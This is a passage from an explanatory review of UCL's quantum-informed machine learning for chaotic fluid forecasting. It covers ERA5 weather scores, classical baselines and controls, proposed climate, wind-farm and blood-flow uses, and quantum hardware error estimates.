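| 24 | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.934 | 0.972 | 327 | 318 |
| 48 | 0.756 | 0.686 | 0.700 | 0.714 | 542 | 620 |
| 72 | 0.558 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.469 | 724 | 814 |
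| 120 | 0.323 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 891 | 961 |
| 168 | 0.201 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 965 | 1,025 |
| 240 | 0.114 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 1,017 | 1,067 |

QIML was the worst of the four models at 24 hours and the best at every later time. The 10% to 39% improvement in the follow-up's abstract is the relative gain in ACC over the unguided Koopman predictor, and it is largest where the scores are lowest. The absolute gain peaks at 0.100 at 72 hours and falls to 0.032 at 240 hours. The 39% gain at 240 hours is an increase from 0.082 to 0.114, and both scores are far below 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast.

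By linear interpolation between the entries, QIML falls below 0.6 at about 67 hours, the unguided predictor at about 57, and the two neural operators at 58 and 59. By the forecasters' convention, the penalty therefore added about ten hours of useful forecast, and none of the models was useful at three days or beyond.

The 48-hour result is better, with a 13% drop in RMSE. That is a 24% cut in mean squared error, more than the 17.25% cut on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The table in the follow-up has no margins of error.

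Wang and colleagues label the errors as metres, but this must be a mistake, because an error of 1,017 metres would be almost a fifth of the height itself. The values make sense as geopotential, which is height multiplied by the strength of gravity, in m²/s². Dividing by 9.8 gives errors at 48 hours of 55 metres for QIML and 63 metres for the unguided predictor.

### Compared with the average weather

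An obvious rival is missing from the table: a forecast that ignores today's weather and gives the long-term average for each place. The published scores are enough to estimate how it would do. If A_f and A_a are the typical sizes of the forecast and actual anomalies, then approximately

RMSE² = A_f² + A_a² − 2 × ACC × A_f × A_a.

A forecast of the average has no anomalies, so its error is A_a. The smallest possible error for a given ACC is A_a√(1 − ACC²). At 24 hours, the AFNO had an ACC of 0.972 and an error of 191, so A_a can't be much more than 813 (191/0.235).

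QIML's error was already 891 at 120 hours. By the fifth day at the latest, the long-term average would have had a lower error than any of the four models. WeatherBench, the benchmark whose scoring conventions the researchers followed, supports this estimate. It lists an error of 816 for a forecast that gives the average for the time of year, although on a coarser grid and for slightly different years.

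This comparison is partly unfair to QIML, since squared error favours a motionless average over realistic weather in the wrong places. ECMWF puts the eventual error of such weather at A_a√2, which is 41% higher than the average's error. Even so, the comparison means that the ten-day forecasts can only be justified by their realism, and that the ACC gains at those ranges have little practical meaning. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues similarly describe the long-range contribution as stability "rather than pointwise skill".

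### From 13 to 20 days

The researchers tested that stability by running the models to 480 hours. Between 312 and 480 hours, the errors of the three classical models changed by less than 0.6% because their maps had stopped changing. QIML's error rose from 1,046 to 1,099, and its maps still showed moving waves in the middle latitudes. A value of about 780 for A_a fits most of the published scores and puts ECMWF's limit at about 1,100, so QIML's final error was almost exactly what would be expected from a forecast of realistic but unrelated weather.

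The researchers also measured how far each model's spatial spectrum was from that of ERA5:

| Model | Distance from the ERA5 spectrum | Maps after 312 hours |
|---|---|---|
| QIML | 0.0019 | still changing |
| AFNO | 0.0027 | frozen |
| Koopman without a prior | 0.054 | frozen |
| FNO | 0.069 | frozen |

QIML did best, but the AFNO came close with a single frozen map, so the changing maps are the better evidence here.

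The frozen maps were also less accurate than a forecast of average weather. The unguided predictor's error at 240 hours was 1,067, about 30% higher than the average would score, even though Wang and colleagues describe the maps as smooth and nearly uniform from west to east, which suggests something like the average. Almost any classical fix could easily have beaten these baselines. None of them was trained on forecasts of several steps, although the researchers acknowledge that this is known to improve rollouts.

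The penalty may have given QIML some of that training, because the network has to make at least two forecasts in a row to calculate a covariance over 48 hours. The unguided predictor had the penalty's weight set to zero and was trained only on single steps. Part of QIML's gain could therefore come from training on longer forecasts, regardless of the target covariance. Training the unguided predictor on two- or three-day forecasts would show how large that part is.

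In the follow-up, the encoded state has four times as many numbers as the grid has points, or 116,160 on the 1.5-degree grid. The Koopman matrix would then have about 13 billion entries, but the table of model sizes lists roughly 700,000 parameters for the whole network. The network must have used a smaller grid or a matrix with a much simpler structure, and anyone repeating the experiment will need the code to find out which.

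### The classical covariance

The main question about these results is whether the covariance had to come from a quantum circuit. The circuit contributes only the covariance, Σ_Q, to the loss, and anyone with the ERA5 data can calculate a covariance directly.

In the June version, Wang and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced Σ_Q with the covariance of the training data and kept every other setting. The run failed to converge. The penalty was about 20,000, compared with about 0.5 for the Q-Prior, and far exceeded the rest of the loss. They concluded that the Q-Prior "acts as a calibrated, drop-in regulariser" and said the next step was a run with a classical covariance of matching scale.

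The failed run is not evidence for or against quantum circuits. The penalty is a squared difference, so a ratio of 40,000 between the two penalty values corresponds to a factor of about 200 in covariance, or 14 in the units of the field. Such a mismatch arises when one covariance uses normalised heights and the other doesn't, or when the two matrices have different sizes. The usual fix is to divide by a constant or choose a smaller λ. The researchers had tuned λ for the Q-Prior by picking the value with the best ACC at 144 hours on validation data, but they didn't do the same for the classical target.

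The October revision includes a test with a classical covariance target of matched scale. Based on that test, it attributes the forecast gain to regularising towards invariant statistics, which a classical covariance also contains. The improvement in the weather forecasts is therefore evidence for adding a covariance penalty to a Koopman network, but it does not support the idea that the covariance should come from qubits.

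The control's result is unsurprising, because the researchers trained their circuits to match the data's covariance and report agreement to within about 1%. Two targets that differ by 1% should train nearly identical networks, apart from differences due to random starting values. The correlation was much less accurate, as it was with the circuit for the hardware runs. In June, a ten-qubit circuit of the same design as the weather model's gave a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.96 in the data. Training it for five times as long raised the correlation only to 0.66, and adding layers lowered it. The error in the correlation would not have affected a penalty that used only the covariance.

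The team also made the forecasts without a quantum processor, emulating the circuits on NVIDIA graphics processors and using exact probabilities in place of measurements. The follow-up used IQM's machines only in separate tests of reading out a trained circuit, including the two-copy measurements.

In the June version's discussion, Wang and colleagues accept that any statistic they extract from the circuit can be computed from the classical training data. Proving quantum advantage for the whole forecasting process would therefore require data from a quantum process, or a theory that ties long-term stability to statistics that are hard to read out classically, and the team leaves both open.

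### Statistics beyond the covariance

If a single covariance helps, a richer description of the atmosphere might help more. The October revision adds two experiments on this.

One concerns planetary waves. Around a circle of latitude, the 500-hectopascal height is a sum of waves, and the one with five crests has the form

A cos(5ℓ − φ),

where ℓ is the longitude, A is the wave's strength and φ is its phase, which determines where the crests are. At 45 degrees north the crests are about 5,700 kilometres apart. A change of 90 degrees in φ moves them all by 18 degrees of longitude. A covariance averaged over every longitude is the same wherever the crests are, so it contains no information about φ. Mountains and coastlines make some positions more common than others, which gives a network something to learn from the phase.

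Wang and colleagues found that statistics of this wave's phase were useful on their own and complemented the covariance. This result is more interesting than the covariance gain because it identifies something specific that the simpler penalty leaves out. But the phase is also easy to compute classically, by taking a Fourier transform of the ERA5 maps.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the single covariance with the complete joint distribution of heights at two locations, using 1,023 independent numbers instead of one. The ACC at 144 hours rose by about 1.2%, or about 0.003, given QIML's score of roughly 0.26 in the table. They ran this comparison with a single random seed, and a difference that small could easily disappear or change sign with another.

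The result agrees with the channel-flow experiments, where statistics of four or more locations added almost nothing to the forecast. It weakens the argument that QIML will need quantum memory, because the circuit's advantage over a table grows with the number of locations it describes jointly, but so far nearly all the benefit to the forecasts has come from statistics of one or two locations. Wang and colleagues suggest that a predictor running on a future error-corrected quantum computer could use higher-order statistics in ways the present classical network can't.

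### The leading AI weather models

The follow-up doesn't compare QIML with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FengWu or FourCastNet, some of the best-known AI weather models. Wang and colleagues say these models work at higher resolution and with more variables, so they "are not directly comparable under the present protocol".

Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a quarter-degree grid with about a million points and 227 numbers at each, some 8,000 times as many values as a UCL map. Leaving such models out of the comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a covariance penalty does to a Koopman network. It is harder to justify in a paper that presents medium-range forecasting as a workflow of scientific value, because someone choosing a forecast doesn't care how many variables the model needed. The comparison isn't technically difficult either, since WeatherBench 2 routinely reduces the output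 of these models to a 1.5-degree grid and scores the 500-hectopascal height by itself.

QIML would be far less accurate than current weather forecasting systems. ECMWF's conventional forecast had an error of 154 after three days and 334 after five in the original WeatherBench figures, compared with 724 and 891 for QIML. The leading AI models have since matched or beaten ECMWF's conventional forecasts on most measures. ECMWF began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July, and the US weather service introduced its own AI models in December 2025. By late 2026, forecasters routinely have both AI and conventional predictions, with ACC scores that stay above 0.6 for more than a week.

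Adding the covariance penalty to one of these stronger models would be a more useful experiment than a direct comparison. The stronger models have a milder form of the same fault, because training on squared error makes their long forecasts too smooth. Developers already have classical remedies, such as training on a spread of possible forecasts instead of a single best guess, and the penalty would have to improve on those.

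## Proposed uses in climate, wind-farm design and blood-flow simulation

UCL's April press release suggested that QIML could help researchers forecast the climate, design wind farms and model blood flow. The team has not published a test of any of these uses. In the article, Wang and colleagues call a future version of the method a "blueprint for realizing practical quantum advantage in computational fluid dynamics and climate science". They also propose using the channel-flow model in engineering simulations, but they do not discuss wind farms or blood flow.

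In June, Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the team had so far validated QIML on "canonical chaotic benchmarks", and named climate and biology, specifically variation between cells, as the next areas to explore. Xue proposed the blood-flow use in an interview with IQM, which has a commercial interest in such uses.

A search in early December 2026 found no published application of QIML to climate, wind farms or blood flow, but it found two related papers by other groups, both from November.

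### Climate: statistics that keep changing

Climate modelling suits QIML's aims better than daily weather forecasting does. Planning flood defences for 2050, for example, requires knowing how often extreme rain will fall, not whether it will rain on a given day. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that climate is an area "where long-term statistical fidelity over extended rollouts is the central modelling challenge".

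The closest published result to a climate simulation is the ERA5 test, whose longest forecast had 20 daily steps. A 30-year climate run would need about 11,000. The ERA5 network also has no input for greenhouse gases or ocean temperatures, so it cannot respond to the causes of warming.

The prior raises a more basic problem. An invariant measure exists only if the rule F that moves the system forward stays the same. In a warming climate the rule changes with time, and the distribution changes with it:

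μₜ₊₁(A) = μₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(A)).

A prior trained on past data pulls a forecast back towards the past. Suppose daily maximum temperatures in summer follow a bell curve with an average of 25°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. About 2.3% of days then exceed 33°C, and if the average rises by 2°C, that share rises to 6.7%. If days are classed only as above or below 33°C, a network that correctly predicted the warmer summers would have a KL penalty of 0.029 nats against the old prior, while a network that ignored the warming would have no penalty.

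The covariance penalty in the weather model would be less harmful in that it would not discourage a uniform rise in the 500-hectopascal heights, since adding the same amount to every height leaves the covariance unchanged. Warming raises these heights because warm air expands. The penalty would still discourage changes in how much the weather varies, which planners also need to know about.

Training the prior only on recent years would reduce the mismatch, but ten years of data contain about one example of a once-a-decade storm. Simulations of the future are a better source. Climate centres run the same model many times with the same greenhouse-gas scenario but slightly different starting states, and the spread of the runs at a given date estimates μₜ. A prior trained on those runs would describe the model's version of the 2050 climate, including its errors. The runs would already contain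 many of the statistics the planner wanted, so QIML would be useful mainly for generating more weather sequences with little computation.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the company TuringQ and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tackle a simpler version of the problem in *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics*. They note that a prior trained under one set of conditions may be inaccurate under another. Their simulated circuit takes a parameter λ as input and returns a different distribution for each value. They tested it on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, at 96 heating strengths they had left out of training.

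Zhou and colleagues measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The largest error was 0.0028 after training at five strengths of heating and 0.121 after training at only two. An ordinary computer could also store the five training histograms, which take up 1,280 numbers compared with the circuit's 2,976 weights, and blend the nearest two. They don't report how well that would work.

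All their test values of λ lay inside the training range. In a climate version, λ might be the concentration of carbon dioxide. That concentration rose from about 337 to 401 parts per million between 1979 and 2015, the period of UCL's weather training data, and many scenarios for this century go well above 500. A prior trained on observations would have to extrapolate to those levels, and so would the forecasting network. Zhou and colleagues instead trained each forecasting network on data from the same conditions as its test.

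Their paper is also the closest so far to an outside re-test of QIML, because it uses UCL's data and network designs for two of the systems. Adding a prior cut the mean squared error by 1.42% over 500 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and by 66.0% over 318 steps on Kolmogorov flow. These figures aren't directly comparable with UCL's 17.25% and 6.57%, which cover the first 100 steps. Zhou and colleagues also trained only one network of each kind and used different statistics in their priors. For Kolmogorov flow, they used an energy-type spectrum instead of a velocity histogram, which may explain part of the larger gain.

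### Wind farms: turbulence at the inlet

A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a 10% slower wind carries 27% less power. Designers need to know how much each wake recovers before it reaches the next turbine, and how much gusts will strain the blades.

Turbulence in the incoming wind speeds up the recovery by mixing faster air into the wake. A simple model that engineers have used since the 1980s gives the fractional loss of speed at a distance x behind a rotor of radius R as

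(1 − √(1 − C)) / (1 + kx/R)²,

where C measures the rotor's drag and k the rate of mixing. With C = 0.8 and turbines seven rotor diameters apart, the second turbine has about 53% of the first one's power if k is 0.05, and 65% if k is 0.075. A simulation with unrealistic incoming turbulence could therefore get the farm's output badly wrong.

For detailed studies, engineers use large-eddy simulation (LES), which calculates the large eddies and approximates the effect of the small ones. The closest published result is UCL's channel-flow model, which is intended to supply turbulent inflow for such simulations. To use it, an engineer would have to rescale each frame to the height and speed of the real wind, interpolate between grid points and between frames, and add the two missing velocity components while conserving mass.

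The frames may also be too far apart in time. If they are evenly spaced, the fluid moves between 0.17 and 3 channel half-heights from one frame to the next, depending on how the team defined a turnover time. In a layer of air 500 metres deep, that would be 84 metres to 1.5 kilometres. A large-eddy simulation with 10-metre cells needs new values at least once for every 10 metres the air moves, or roughly 8 to 150 times as often.

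The friction Reynolds number of the channel is 180. For air with a friction velocity of 0.4 metres per second in a 500-metre layer, it is

0.4 × 500 / 0.000015 ≈ 13 million.

This gap of about 74,000 times is less serious than it looks, because an LES doesn't calculate the smallest eddies. But the physics near the surface also differs. In the channel, viscosity strongly affects the flow up to about 30 wall units from the wall, a sixth of the way to the middle. In the atmosphere, 30 wall units is about a millimetre, so grass, trees and waves shape the flow instead.

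Turbulence also depends on temperature. Warm air rising on a sunny day strengthens it, while cool air near the ground on a clear night suppresses it and lets wakes last longer. UCL would have to train both the network and the prior on atmospheric simulations, using either a separate prior for each type of weather or a conditional prior like Zhou and colleagues'.

Wind engineers also have established alternatives. The Mann model, a standard classical method, generates all three velocity components from three adjustable parameters. Xue co-wrote a paper on another classical turbulence generator in 2022, and the QIML article cites machine-learning generators from 2019 and 2022. The article does not compare QIML with any of them. It suggests using QIML at the boundary between a low-compute simulation of the average flow and an LES, where engineers have to add realistic eddies. This is a sensible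 place to try it because only the eddies' statistics have to be right.

### Blood flow: one patient, often without chaos

A doctor treating a stroke needs to know how much blood is reaching a particular part of the patient's brain and how removing a clot would change that. Xue told IQM that the most accurate simulation can take up to 24 hours on the fastest supercomputer, which is too long to be useful during a stroke.

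Coveney's group introduced the blood-flow program HemeLB in 2008. It uses the lattice Boltzmann method, as the channel simulation did, to calculate flow through vessels whose shapes come from a patient's scans. HemeLB could supply training data for QIML. The published QIML result closest to blood flow is the channel flow, but the channel has straight walls and a steady driving force, whereas arteries bend and branch, and blood flows through them in pulses.

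Much of the blood flow in the brain is not chaotic. For an artery 3 millimetres wide, with blood moving at half a metre per second, the Reynolds number is

0.5 × 0.003 / 0.0000035 ≈ 430.

Turbulence in a straight pipe usually needs a Reynolds number of about 2,000 or more. Below that, a steady pulse generally produces nearly the same flow at every beat. The Reynolds number in the aorta can reach about 7,000 at the peak of a beat, and flow can also become irregular in a severely narrowed artery or in some aneurysms. The case for using QIML is stronger for these flows.

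Where blood flow repeats, a forecast can be right at each moment, so there is less reason to accept one that only gets the statistics right. A velocity histogram would also leave out much of what a doctor needs, such as the order in which the velocities occur and which branch of an artery receives too little blood.

Training a new QIML model for each patient would also save no time, because the model learns from simulated flow and the 24-hour simulation would have to run first. To avoid this, the network would have to learn from many earlier patients and then work on a vessel it had never seen. In all of UCL's published tests, the training and test data come from the same type of flow in the same geometry. A conditional prior might help, but Zhou and colleagues varied only one parameter. Describing a vessel with ten parameters and trying five values of each would give almost ten million combinations.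 Choosing examples carefully could greatly reduce that number, but nobody has shown by how much for QIML.

Vessels also don't fit neatly on the square grids that UCL's networks use. *Realizing Unstructured PDE Forecasting on Superconducting Quantum Processors* (Connerty, Eastridge and colleagues, 2026) uses a different quantum method that can handle irregular shapes. The test case is flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices regularly, on a mesh of 33,824 cells of varying size. A classical network compresses the flow data on the mesh into a short list of numbers, and a fixed quantum circuit turns the list into extra features. A linear formula then uses the list and the features to predict the next list.

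Across this flow and a chemical-reaction model, the quantum features reduced the prediction error by 21% to 43% compared with the linear formula alone. Connerty and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare the method with other classical designs to show that it is useful in practice. Simple nonlinear features calculated on a laptop might help just as much. The experiment shows that a hybrid method can work on an irregular mesh, but the classical network handles the geometry, and the researchers tested only one cylinder.

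### The hardware the team expects to need

Wang and colleagues' near-term range for weather data is about 50 qubits and fewer than 20 layers. In their supplement, they estimate that a 1024 × 1024 grid would need 30 to 50 qubits, 50 to 100 layers and a two-qubit gate fidelity above 99.9%. Wang told IQM that weather forecasting may need only "30 to 50 high-fidelity qubits", but did not give a number of layers.

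The supplement's estimate starts with 20 qubits, because 2²⁰ bit strings can label the grid's 1,048,576 points, and adds more qubits for other variables. This assumes that each bit string represents a position. The prior seems more likely to be a histogram of velocities, in which case a larger grid needs no extra qubits. At five qubits per location, 50 qubits would let the prior describe ten locations jointly, but in UCL's channel experiments, describing more than two jointly brought almost no benefit.

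The table extends the rough error calculation for the channel-flow run to larger circuits and more accurate chips. It gives the chance that every two-qubit gate works, starting from the 99.29% fidelity of IQM's Garnet chip.

| Circuit | Two-qubit gates | At 99.29% | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 qubits, 8 layers (channel-flow run) | 72 | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 qubits, 20 layers | 980 | 0.09% | 38% | 91% |
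| 30 qubits, 50 layers | 1,450 | 0.003% | 23% | 87% |
| 50 qubits, 100 layers | 4,900 | practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

Garnet has too few qubits for the larger circuits, and a bigger chip with the same fidelity would produce almost pure noise. A fidelity of 99.9% would make the near-term range plausible, since QIML tolerated an imperfect prior in the channel flow. The largest circuit would need a higher fidelity, because at 99.9% fewer than one run in a hundred would be free of errors.

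In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues say leading superconducting machines operate near 99.9% fidelity, but they cite works from 2018 to 2020. Better evidence comes from Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion machine, Helios, launched in November 2025 with a stated two-qubit fidelity of 99.92%. By the same calculation, a circuit of 50 qubits and 20 layers would run on Helios without a gate error about 46% of the time, and one with 100 layers about 2% of the time. However, trapped-ion machines are slow. At ten measurements per second, the million measurements in UCL's training schedule would take 28 hours.

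The number of qubits can also be a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to run. When Zhou and colleagues translated their eight-qubit conditional circuit into operations for IBM's Torino processor, it needed 28,462 two-qubit gates. They estimated the chance of an error-free run at about 5 in 10⁴⁶. They switched to a photonic device for their hardware test, which measures how light passes through an optical circuit, and trained a classical model to combine the measurements. On the Lorenz system, the photonic setup's average error was nearly nine times that of the simulated circuit, even with 17 training values instead of five.
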